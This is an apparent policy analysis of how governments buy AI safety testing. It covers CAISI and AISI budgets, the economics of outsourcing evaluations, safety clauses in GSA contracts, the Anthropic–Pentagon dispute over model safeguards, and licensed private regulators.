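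Back-checks suit tests better than judgments. A second team can repeat a test on a stored copy of the same model, so a buyer could pay for a randomly chosen one in five tests to be rerun by people who have not seen the first result. If the original tests cost $10 million, the repeats would add roughly $2 million. For a judgment such as whether a company takes warnings seriously, a second team can only read the same transcripts and interview notes and reach its own conclusion.

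The Gujarat factories cleaned up because truthful readings went to a regulator that could punish them. AI evaluators also lack such a regulator to report to. Under the voluntary agreements of 2026, an unfavourable report goes to the developer and, after redactions, to the public. The 61-page report from the pilot at OpenAI went to the company, which had the strongest reason to keep it private. A government that pays for an evaluation should receive the unredacted report, under the same duty of confidentiality as the evaluators, so that it can see trade secrets without exposing them to competitors.

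## Governments as buyers of safety testing

A government that pays for an evaluation can insist on seeing the whole report. It can hire its own testers, contract with specialists, give grants to outside researchers or leave the testing to developers. The United States and Britain each have a small public testing body, and both have also used outside companies.

### Four ways to obtain a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares the four approaches. It covers who should develop a test, not who should run it, but the two jobs overlap because evaluators often need to know in detail how a test works before they can interpret the result.

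| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government body | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up outside suppliers |
| A government body with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge under close oversight | Expensive, and takes time to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | Room for experiments, and several groups can repeat the same work | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
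| The developer | Expertise at a low cost | Conflict of interest, weak oversight |

The memo proposes nine criteria for choosing a tester. Four concern the risk: the expertise a test requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and how strongly the tester wants to prevent the harm. The other five concern the testing method, including how much access to the model it requires and what it costs to develop. The buyer first rules out anyone who could not do the work, then picks the most suitable of the rest.

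Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may need classified data, which rules out most private groups. Biological testing is less restrictive. Many useful tests measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn buyers not to overestimate how often testers need a security clearance. If serious harm could come soon and no good test exists, they would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest. If a developer plans to let anyone download the model, the testers must be able to retrain it, because criminals will be able to as well.

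### What a contract cannot specify

A contractor can deliver everything the contract asks for and still do a poor test. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when this problem is serious enough for a government to do a job itself. In their model, the manager of a service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), a loss that nobody can write into the contract in advance. Improvements are worth β(i). If each unit of effort costs 1, the best amounts for society satisfy

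c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private contractor can cut costs without permission. It keeps the whole saving and ignores the lost quality, so it cuts too much, continuing until c′(e) = 1. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, and in the model it gets half the gain. It therefore improves quality too little, stopping at β′(i)/2 = 1. A public employee needs approval for either kind of change. He also gets a smaller share of the gain, because the government could use much of the idea without him, so he does too little of both.

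Suppose a government pays a company a fixed price to test an AI model for virus-related dangers. The company can save $100,000 by replacing two experienced virologists with recent graduates. The report will look the same, but the test is more likely to miss a danger, which costs the public $300,000. The company makes the switch, while the manager of a public laboratory, who can't keep the savings, has no reason to. Now suppose a better way of drawing out a model's hidden abilities costs $100,000 to develop and is worth $300,000. The company develops it because it can bargain for $150,000 of that value, but a public employee who can expect only a quarter, or $75,000, does not.

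Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the case for public provision is strongest when hidden cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little. They thought maximum-security prisons fitted this description, since no contract can anticipate every situation in which a guard might use force. AI safety testing fits it only partly. The quality of testing is hard to see, which favours public testers, but innovation matters because the methods go out of date quickly, and that strengthens the case for outside contractors.

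Under this model, it makes sense for governments to buy new methods from outside, where the incentive to invent is stronger, and to leave the final judgment about danger to their own staff. They can also hire contractors to run established tests repeatedly, provided they check the work. In the virus example, if the government reran the tests behind one report in five and always caught the switch when it did, a penalty of more than $500,000 would make the switch unprofitable.

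Governments should also check who owns an evaluator. In February 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as the first outside company approved to evaluate models on its behalf. Scale mainly sold training data to AI developers. Developers could volunteer to have Scale test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the government. The arrangement could allow more testing without more public staff. Four months later, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. A single sale can end an evaluator's independence, though nothing suggests that Scale altered a result. A contract should let the government leave if a developer buys a stake in the evaluator.

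### What governments spend

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US government tester of frontier models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the administration has since renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

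CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The budget agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ reserved at least $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so even that amount was not guaranteed. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises the total to about $15 million a year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

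Two proposals would increase CAISI's funding. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $28.0 million, up from what NIST counts as $11.0 million now. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) also shows a cut in NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to provide the money separately.

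The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he withdrew it after acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer reports that a House rule stops such bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, currently $20 million for CAISI.

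In November 2026, the Senate's budget writers published their own plans for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the bill supports at NIST and two other agencies. The committee majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for CAISI. None of this was law by the end of November. Congress had frozen federal spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December, and Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that a senior Democrat wanted to extend the freeze until her party took control of Congress in the new year. Without a settled budget for the current year, a testing body will find it hard to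 guarantee anyone a job for the next three years.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. An Associated Press report in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget. The two ratios use different figures for CAISI's funding, but both imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

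AISI does much of its testing itself and buys some from outside. In January 2025, its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced a plan for a supplier framework, an agreed list of companies it could order work from. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimated the framework's value at £19.5 million over three years, before tax. The announcement invited discussion of the plan and did not oblige DSIT to buy anything.

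An earlier purchase did go ahead. AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", so it set up a fund to buy them from outsiders and hired a small company, Smarter Society, to administer it. Bids for the contract closed on 9 October 2024 and work began 12 days later, partly because DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of suppliers already admitted to bid. The work ended on 31 March 2025. The notice from DSIT (2025), published six months later, gives a maximum value of £5.3 million and a final value of £2.3 million. It does not separate Smarter Society's fee from any money passed on to the people who wrote the tests, so the cost of one evaluation can't be worked out from it.

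The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, buys safety testing by type of risk. In 2025, it invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million, divided into six lots. Five covered risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents. Separate lots let specialists bid for the part they understand, though the AI Office then has to combine the results.

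| Purchase | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, about $15 million with the loan | In force |
| CAISI, administration's request for 2027 | $28.0 million | Requested |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Passed by a House committee |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million a year | Amendment withdrawn |
| AISI | About $80–90 million a year | In force |
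| AISI supplier framework | £19.5 million over three years | Planned in 2025 |
| AISI evaluation fund | £2.3 million over five months | Completed in 2025 |
| European AI Office technical help | About €9 million in six lots | Tendered in 2025 |

### What a serious evaluation costs

Running a model through an existing test is cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or just under $2 per run. Longer tasks and newer models can cost far more per run.

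Paying people costs more. METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours, to find out how long the tasks in its *HCAST* test suite (2025) take a human. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost over $150,000, not including the cost of testing models.

The virus question also needs a comparison group. One group of novices attempts laboratory tasks with the model's help, and another attempts them with only ordinary internet searches. If a proportion p₁ succeed without the model and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

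n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 100 people in each group if the model raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, and about 200 if it raises the rate only to 20%. A small study that finds no difference therefore gives little reassurance.

An invented budget for the 200-person version, with assumed prices, might look like this:

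| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2,000 long runs at $20 | $40,000 |
| Comparison groups | 200 people for 40 hours at $40 an hour | $320,000 |
| Specialists | Six people for three months at $25,000 a month | $450,000 |
| Laboratory, ethics review and administration | | $190,000 |
| Total | | $1 million |

Computing power is 4% of the bill, so free access to a model saves the government little compared with what it pays people. Detecting the smaller effect would double the cost of the comparison groups to $640,000. Testing the next model would cost less, because the government could reuse the tasks and possibly the results of the group that worked without AI.

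On these figures, CAISI could buy ten evaluations a year with its $10 million if it spent nothing on permanent staff. Britain's planned framework is worth £6.5 million a year, or about £720,000 for each of the nine kinds of work it covers. That is enough for roughly one such evaluation of each kind a year, while developers release several important models in the same period.

### One purchase from specification to use

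To buy the virus test, AISI would start by writing a specification. DSIT's plan named broad fields, such as chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, and persuasion and deception, and excluded ordinary AI services that the government could buy elsewhere. An order for a particular test has to be much more precise. It should identify the model version, the tasks, the size of the groups and the result that would cause concern. It should also give AISI ownership of the questions, so it can reuse them and keep them secret.

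AISI then vets the suppliers. DSIT's plan required bidders to meet Cyber Essentials, a government standard for basic computer security, and to follow its rules for handling sensitive official material. Strict rules protect dangerous information but exclude small university groups, some of which may have the best virologists. AISI could exclude fewer of them by keeping the sensitive tasks on its own premises and letting outside experts work on the rest.

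The supplier also needs access to the model. AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers, and a contract between AISI and a testing laboratory does not bind the developer. If the developer delivers the model a month late, six specialists at $25,000 a month each will cost $150,000 while they wait. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could broker access for outside groups or require developers to grant it. The European AI Office has more leverage because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, even confirming that an agreement exists can become difficult. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why, according to Transformer.

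Testing depends on who is available to do it. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more in private companies. He wants CAISI to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Short postings bring in current knowledge, but a tester who expects to join a developer next year may hesitate to offend it, much as the Gujarat auditors hesitated to offend the factories. A cap also limits the number of technical experts CAISI can hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing it, then withdrew that amendment too.

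The testers then write a report, and someone decides who may read it. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which covers their hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the framework was still secret. The government has good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, but much weaker reasons to hide what result would count as a failure. Outsiders need that information to judge how demanding the test was.

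CAISI's independence within government is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics quoted in the N+ version of the story fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, and both could happen. CAISI has also had no permanent head since its last director resigned, and the one before him lost the job within days of starting.

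Finally, testing is useful only if someone acts on the results. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the US government imposed export controls that took them offline. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision, which came from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Neither federal agencies nor developers are legally required to heed CAISI's advice. Britain's AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers listen to it as well. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This comparison is only suggestive, because CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that nobody disclosed.

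### Whether to enlarge the public testers

One argument for a larger budget is that the sums are small compared with the possible damage. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would cost an extra $90 million a year. If a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, as in the earlier example, the increase would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.91%.

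But testing reduces risk only if someone acts on the findings. Suppose the larger CAISI has a 40% chance each year of finding a serious flaw that the developers missed, and fixing it would halve that 1% risk. The fix is worth $500 million, so the expansion is worth $200 million if developers always fix such flaws. If they fix only 20%, it is worth $40 million, less than half its cost. On these invented figures, the expansion breaks even when developers fix 45%. Developers credit AISI with finding some vulnerabilities, which suggests that they act on some findings voluntarily, but no one has published the rate. A government could start measuring it by recording what happens to each serious finding.

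A larger budget may also pay for work other than safety testing. The $28.0 million request is for promoting American AI abroad and outcompeting foreign rivals, as well as testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Some of the money would go towards analysing Chinese models. In January, Kratsios said CAISI should focus on standards, NIST's traditional strength, but by July he agreed that it could use more resources for testing. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety, and that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department. The Department of Energy, for example, already has supercomputers and staff who handle national security secrets.

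A single public tester could also crowd out other testers. Thurnherr and colleagues prefer a mix of public and private evaluators, and they cite a study of auditing in nine other fields. In those fields, public bodies tended to play a larger part where the risks were high and the information sensitive, but too much public involvement could make the system less efficient. A government that spent its whole testing budget on permanent staff would be limited to one team's methods and blind spots.

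These objections mostly concern what a larger CAISI should do, and they do not show that $10 million is enough. At the invented prices above, that sum would not cover both one full biological evaluation of each important new model and research on hacking and loss of control. CAISI's budget should grow, but in steps, because it cannot hire $90 million worth of scarce specialists in one year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million in the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better. Congress could get more from the same money by guaranteeing the budget for several years, lifting the cap on experts and requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment.

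Developers should also have to reply to each serious finding in writing, with a fix or with reasons for not making one. This would make ignored warnings visible without giving CAISI the power to block a release, which might require a different kind of agency. It would cost almost nothing, whether taxpayers or a levy on developers funded the tests.

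## Safety conditions in contracts for AI systems

A public testing body usually can't make a developer fix a flaw it finds in a model, but a customer can refuse to buy the model until the developer fixes it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists procurement alongside insurance, auditing and investors' checks as ways for markets to encourage safer AI, though it doesn't claim that market forces alone can protect society. A safety condition in a contract needs no separate budget, but the supplier may raise its price to cover the cost of meeting it.

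### The parts of a safety clause

A safety clause needs a requirement, evidence that the supplier meets it, a right to test, a duty to report changes, and a remedy. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many US agencies share, released a draft clause with all five. The table compares GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) with an invented clause for the earlier virus example.

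| Part | GSA's March draft | Invented clause on virus misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and politically neutral | Safeguards that withstand 300 hours of expert attack |
| Evidence | Existing documents, such as the developer's report on the model | The full test record, including abandoned tests and a positive control |
| Right to test | Automated government tests at any time, on the version its staff use | The same, plus attacks by experts the buyer chooses |
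| Changes | Notice within 7 days of identifying a change that materially weakens safeguards | Notice before the change, then a new test |
| Remedy | Suspension until the supplier fixes the problem | Suspension, a deadline for the fix and a partial refund |

The right to test is the strongest part of GSA's draft. The government can use its own questions, including ones about safety, without showing them to the supplier, so the developer cannot train the model on them. But an automated test cannot replace an expert who adapts each attack to the model's last answer. The evidence rule is weaker because a supplier that never ran a relevant test has no existing document to hand over.

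When a supplier plans to replace a model, it must make a reasonable effort to let the government try the new version alongside the old one. The trial lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is enough time to rerun an automated test, but not to recruit 200 people for a laboratory study.

The draft also makes the supplier pay the reasonable cost of removing its system, but only if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke the rules on truthfulness and neutrality. A supplier whose model failed a safety test would not owe that payment. Buyers should check whether any contract also attaches financial penalties to its safety terms, because a supplier will give most attention to the terms that can cost it money.

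### What the current rules cover

The Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued two memoranda on AI, one on using it and one on buying it. In the second, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, where practicable. Agencies must also decide early whether a system is likely to have "high-impact" uses, in which its output would be the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure.

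The companion memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, including human oversight and appeals for people affected by its decisions. An agency must pause or stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these practices, according to the National Law Review. Agencies can grant waivers but must report them publicly.

These rules can cover serious harm, but only from the agency's own use of AI. An agency that used a model to help control a dam would have to consider the people downstream, but one that used the same model to summarise letters would not have to consider, under these rules, whether the model could help someone outside the agency grow a virus. Vought's purchasing memorandum also exempts the intelligence agencies, AI bought as part of a national security system, and common products such as word processors with some AI built in.

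In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) added rules for large language models. The rules implement the presidential order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (Federal News Network, 2025), agencies should ask for enough information to assess how a vendor manages risk, but should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

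The Department of Energy (2026) added these principles to its mandatory purchasing policy in May. The policy also applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Officials there must therefore address political neutrality when they buy a chatbot, but the principles do not cover the model's knowledge of weapons.

In June 2026, GSA published a revised version of its proposed clause and invited comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision applies only where a language model processes government data. It also protects suppliers' trade secrets, and a supplier owes removal costs only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The notice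 requirement is fair to suppliers, but the trade secret rule may cause the same trouble as redactions do for embedded evaluators.

A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses are voluntary and were last updated in March 2025. The full version is for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and a lighter version covers other uses. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow audits. It leaves payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer has to write the financial remedy itself.

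| Rules | Status | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's April 2025 memoranda | In force | Only from the agency's own use |
| OMB's December 2025 memorandum | In force | Not covered; concerns truthfulness and neutrality |
| GSA's clause | Proposed | No specific requirement; the March draft allowed safety tests of the version agencies use |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Only from the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse of it |

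None of these rules sets a safety margin against catastrophic misuse of the underlying model by someone other than the buyer.

### How customers' demands reach the developer

In Tsoy's model, a developer supplies an AI system to competing travel agencies. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a traveller bad legal advice, cost the agencies money but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer still has a reason to prevent them, because it can charge higher access fees for a system that saves the agencies money. Its profit is the fees minus the cost of running the system and of safety training.

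Let n be the developer's safety training and k the extra training that one agency does. The developer's training is less relevant to travel, so it counts for only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each agency chooses k to minimise the sum of its accident costs and its training costs:

H / (k + n^ρ)^β + λk

H is what accidents would cost the agency with one unit of effective training, β is how fast accidents fall as training increases, and λ is the price of a unit. (H combines two of Tsoy's variables.) The solution is

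k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βH/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Each agency wants K units of training in total and adds whatever the developer has not supplied. If H is $10 million, λ is $100,000 and β is 1, then K is 10. If the developer's training counts for 2 units, each agency adds 8, and if it counts for 4, each adds 6. Accidents are equally common in both cases. A contract that requires the developer to supply 4 units therefore shifts work from the agencies to the developer without reducing accidents. To reduce accidents, the contract has to require more than the 10 units that the agencies would have reached anyway.

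Moving the work to the developer can still save money, because it trains the model once for everybody. Suppose there are eight agencies, ρ is 0.5, the developer also pays $100,000 per unit, and its fees equal half of what its training saves the agencies. It will stop at 4 units, which count as 2. Going up to 16 units, which count as 4, would cost another $1.2 million and save the agencies $1.6 million between them, but the developer would collect only $0.8 million of that, less than the added cost. The agencies would gain by writing the 16 units into a joint contract and paying for them. In the economic model they don't, because each negotiates its fee separately.

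Hard bargaining over price can make this worse. If the agencies cut the developer's share of the savings from a half to a quarter, the developer adds no safety training and leaves its model at the 1 unit it starts with. A government that negotiates a large discount should therefore specify the safety work it expects, because the discount weakens the developer's own incentive to do it.

Competition, however, pushes the agencies to aim for more safety, since safer agencies take sales from their rivals. When eight agencies sell moderately similar services, each aims for 10 units, although Tsoy's formulas imply that their joint profit would be highest at about 5.5. But more competitors also mean fewer sales for each, and going from two agencies to eight lowers each one's target by about 28%. Government departments don't compete for customers, so they lack this incentive to be safer.

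In an extension of the model where the developer shares liability, transferring part of the agencies' existing accident costs to the developer changes neither the amount of training nor anyone's profit, because the developer raises its fees by the same amount. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses, may therefore improve safety less than it appears to. But new liability for harm that nobody previously paid for usually increases training, unless most of the added cost is unavoidable.

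These results assume that the agencies are alike, that more training data makes accidents rarer in a predictable way, and that AI is useful without letting one agency drive the others out of business. The main measure of welfare also omits harm to travellers that the agencies don't pay for. Using the calculation to set a safety margin against an epidemic would be a mistake.

### What a single customer can't buy

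A customer's own interests don't extend beyond its operations. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by the customer's risk aversion. If testing cuts the standard deviation from $4 million to $2 million, and risk aversion is 0.5, the test is worth $1 million to the customer. This calculation excludes harm to outsiders unless the customer deliberately adds it.

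Customers benefit from the safety conditions in one another's contracts. If one agency's test finds a flaw and the developer fixes the shared model, every other customer gets the fix for free, so each would prefer that another customer test first.

Suppliers can also refuse safety conditions. If a supplier earns $1 million a year from an agency, and the safeguard the agency wants costs $3 million a year, the supplier is better off losing the contract. Some agencies have even less leverage. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer federal agencies a year's use of its chatbot for $1. The low price was good for taxpayers, but an agency that has paid only $1 can't enforce a safety clause by withholding payment.

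The supplier and the developer are often different companies. A contractor may build a government service on a model that another company trained and a third hosts. GSA's revised clause separates four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and gives each its own duties, which the main contractor has to pass on. PSC, a trade association of government contractors, calls these obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it and has no reason to sign anything. The contractor would have to run the tests itself or choose another model.

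### One approval for many agencies

Agencies can gain leverage and avoid repeating tests by relying on a shared approval. The US government already does this for cloud security through a programme called FedRAMP. Under a 2022 law, once a service passes a FedRAMP security assessment, other agencies must presume the assessment is adequate for their own use, although they can ask for more if they show a need. A safety approval for AI could work the same way, although FedRAMP itself checks how well a service protects data and does not test whether an AI model has dangerous abilities.

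If N agencies each run a full test at cost T, they spend N × T. With a shared approval, one team runs the full test and each agency checks only what is particular to its own use, at a cost of t. The total is

T + N × t

If 20 agencies share one $1 million test and each runs its own $50,000 local check, they pay $2 million in total, compared with $20 million if each paid for the full test. The local check still matters because a model that is safe for answering questions may not be safe once an agency lets it send payments or open confidential files.

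The shared approval also changes what the supplier will agree to. A single agency worth $1 million a year to the supplier couldn't obtain the $3 million safeguard. If 20 such agencies accept only approved models, refusing would cost the supplier $20 million a year, so the safeguard becomes worth installing. GSA is well placed to organise this. Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026) reports that GSA's clause would apply to all of its schedule and government-wide contracts. Vought's purchasing memorandum also told GSA to set up a private website where agencies can share contract language and negotiated prices. Adding test reports to that website would be a cheap first step.

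A shared approval also spreads mistakes. If the test has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, there is a 20% chance that all 20 agencies will rely on a bad result. Some of the saving should pay for a second team with different methods, which would bring the total cost to only $3 million. If the two teams' errors were independent, the chance that both missed the flaw would be 4%. The approval should also lapse when the developer makes a change that requires a new test under the contract.

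### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Governments can also make suppliers remove safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million to provide AI for defence work, was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

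Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. According to Anthropic, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Its officials argued that the law and the military's own policies should set the limits, and that no company should be able to dictate operational decisions or withdraw a tool when commanders needed it.

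The two sides missed a 27 February deadline. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA removed the company from its shared contracts. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

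Both sides had a reasonable point about the contract. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how its armed forces operate, and a manufacturer that doubts its product is safe for some use is right to say so. When a buyer and a supplier disagree in this way, the buyer ordinarily goes elsewhere. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, so the company could afford to lose it. The supply-chain label put much more revenue at risk, because it could also cost Anthropic business with other companies that work for the military.

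GSA released its draft AI clause in March, soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft would have licensed agencies to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Read literally, this ban could apply to a filter that blocks instructions for making a virus, if no law requires the filter. The draft would also have let the government test a system's safety, while ordering the supplier not to apply some of its own safeguards. Crowell & Moring report that GSA's June revision limits the licence to the work described in the contract.

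The dispute is a strong reason to draft safety conditions narrowly, but not to abandon them. A narrow condition specifies the harm, the test and the result that counts as failure, so an official can't use it to punish a supplier for something else. It should limit the penalty to that contract and let the supplier appeal to someone outside the purchasing agency. It should also state that the buyer's general right to lawful use does not oblige the supplier to switch off safeguards the buyer has paid to test.

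## Required audits and licensed private evaluators

A safety clause in a contract binds only the developer that signs it, and a developer that dislikes the clause can sell to someone else. A law can require outside checks of every frontier developer, including the least careful. Because governments have few people who can do these checks, several proposals would license private organisations to do them. The government would then have to make sure the licensed organisations do the checks properly.

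### How a regulatory market works

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, describes the most complete version of this idea. Clark then worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield is a legal scholar who later advised California on strengthening its AI safety laws. They point out that companies pay huge sums to engineers who build AI, while few engineers work on better ways to regulate it. They argue that if companies had to buy regulation, investors would have a reason to fund that work.

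The design has six steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. For self-driving cars, it could be a maximum accident rate. In the virus example, it could be a limit on how often attackers extract dangerous instructions from a model.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show the government that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. It can later switch to another.
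4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and enforces them. It might demand live data from the company, order changes to a product or impose fines.
5. The government tests the results, for instance by attacking systems that the regulator has approved.
6. If the results fall short, the government can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Private regulators compete on price and convenience. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because any regulator that falls short of the outcome the government requires should lose its licence. A government might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Clark and Hadfield also expect companies to share data more readily with a private regulator, under contract, than with a government.

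Few companies build frontier AI, and Clark and Hadfield accept that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Even with five developers and three regulators, at least one regulator would have a single client or none, and a regulator with one client would have a strong reason not to offend it. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easy to switch regulators. These measures would help against a dominant regulator, but they would not increase the number of clients.

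### Earlier cases of private checking

Besides the problem with their fees, the credit-rating agencies were subject to weak oversight. From the 1970s, US regulators wrote the agencies' ratings into the rules for banks, insurers and pension funds, so many borrowers could not sell their bonds without a rating. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approved the agencies, did not supervise their accuracy, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. Because so many rules depended on the ratings, a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe.

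An AI regulator could end up in the same position if one evaluator did most of the required audits. Revoking its licence would leave developers unable to comply with the law. The rules should therefore specify in advance who takes over the work and whether the evaluator's past approvals remain valid.

Aircraft certification went wrong in another way. Until 2004, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed engineers inside aircraft companies to check designs. The companies paid them, but they reported to the FAA. Under a new system, manufacturers such as Boeing chose and managed these people themselves. A government inquiry found that one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 of them had reviewed only nine in fiscal 2014. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing added poorly documented flight software. Clark and Hadfield suspect that weak FAA oversight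 was the root of the failure.

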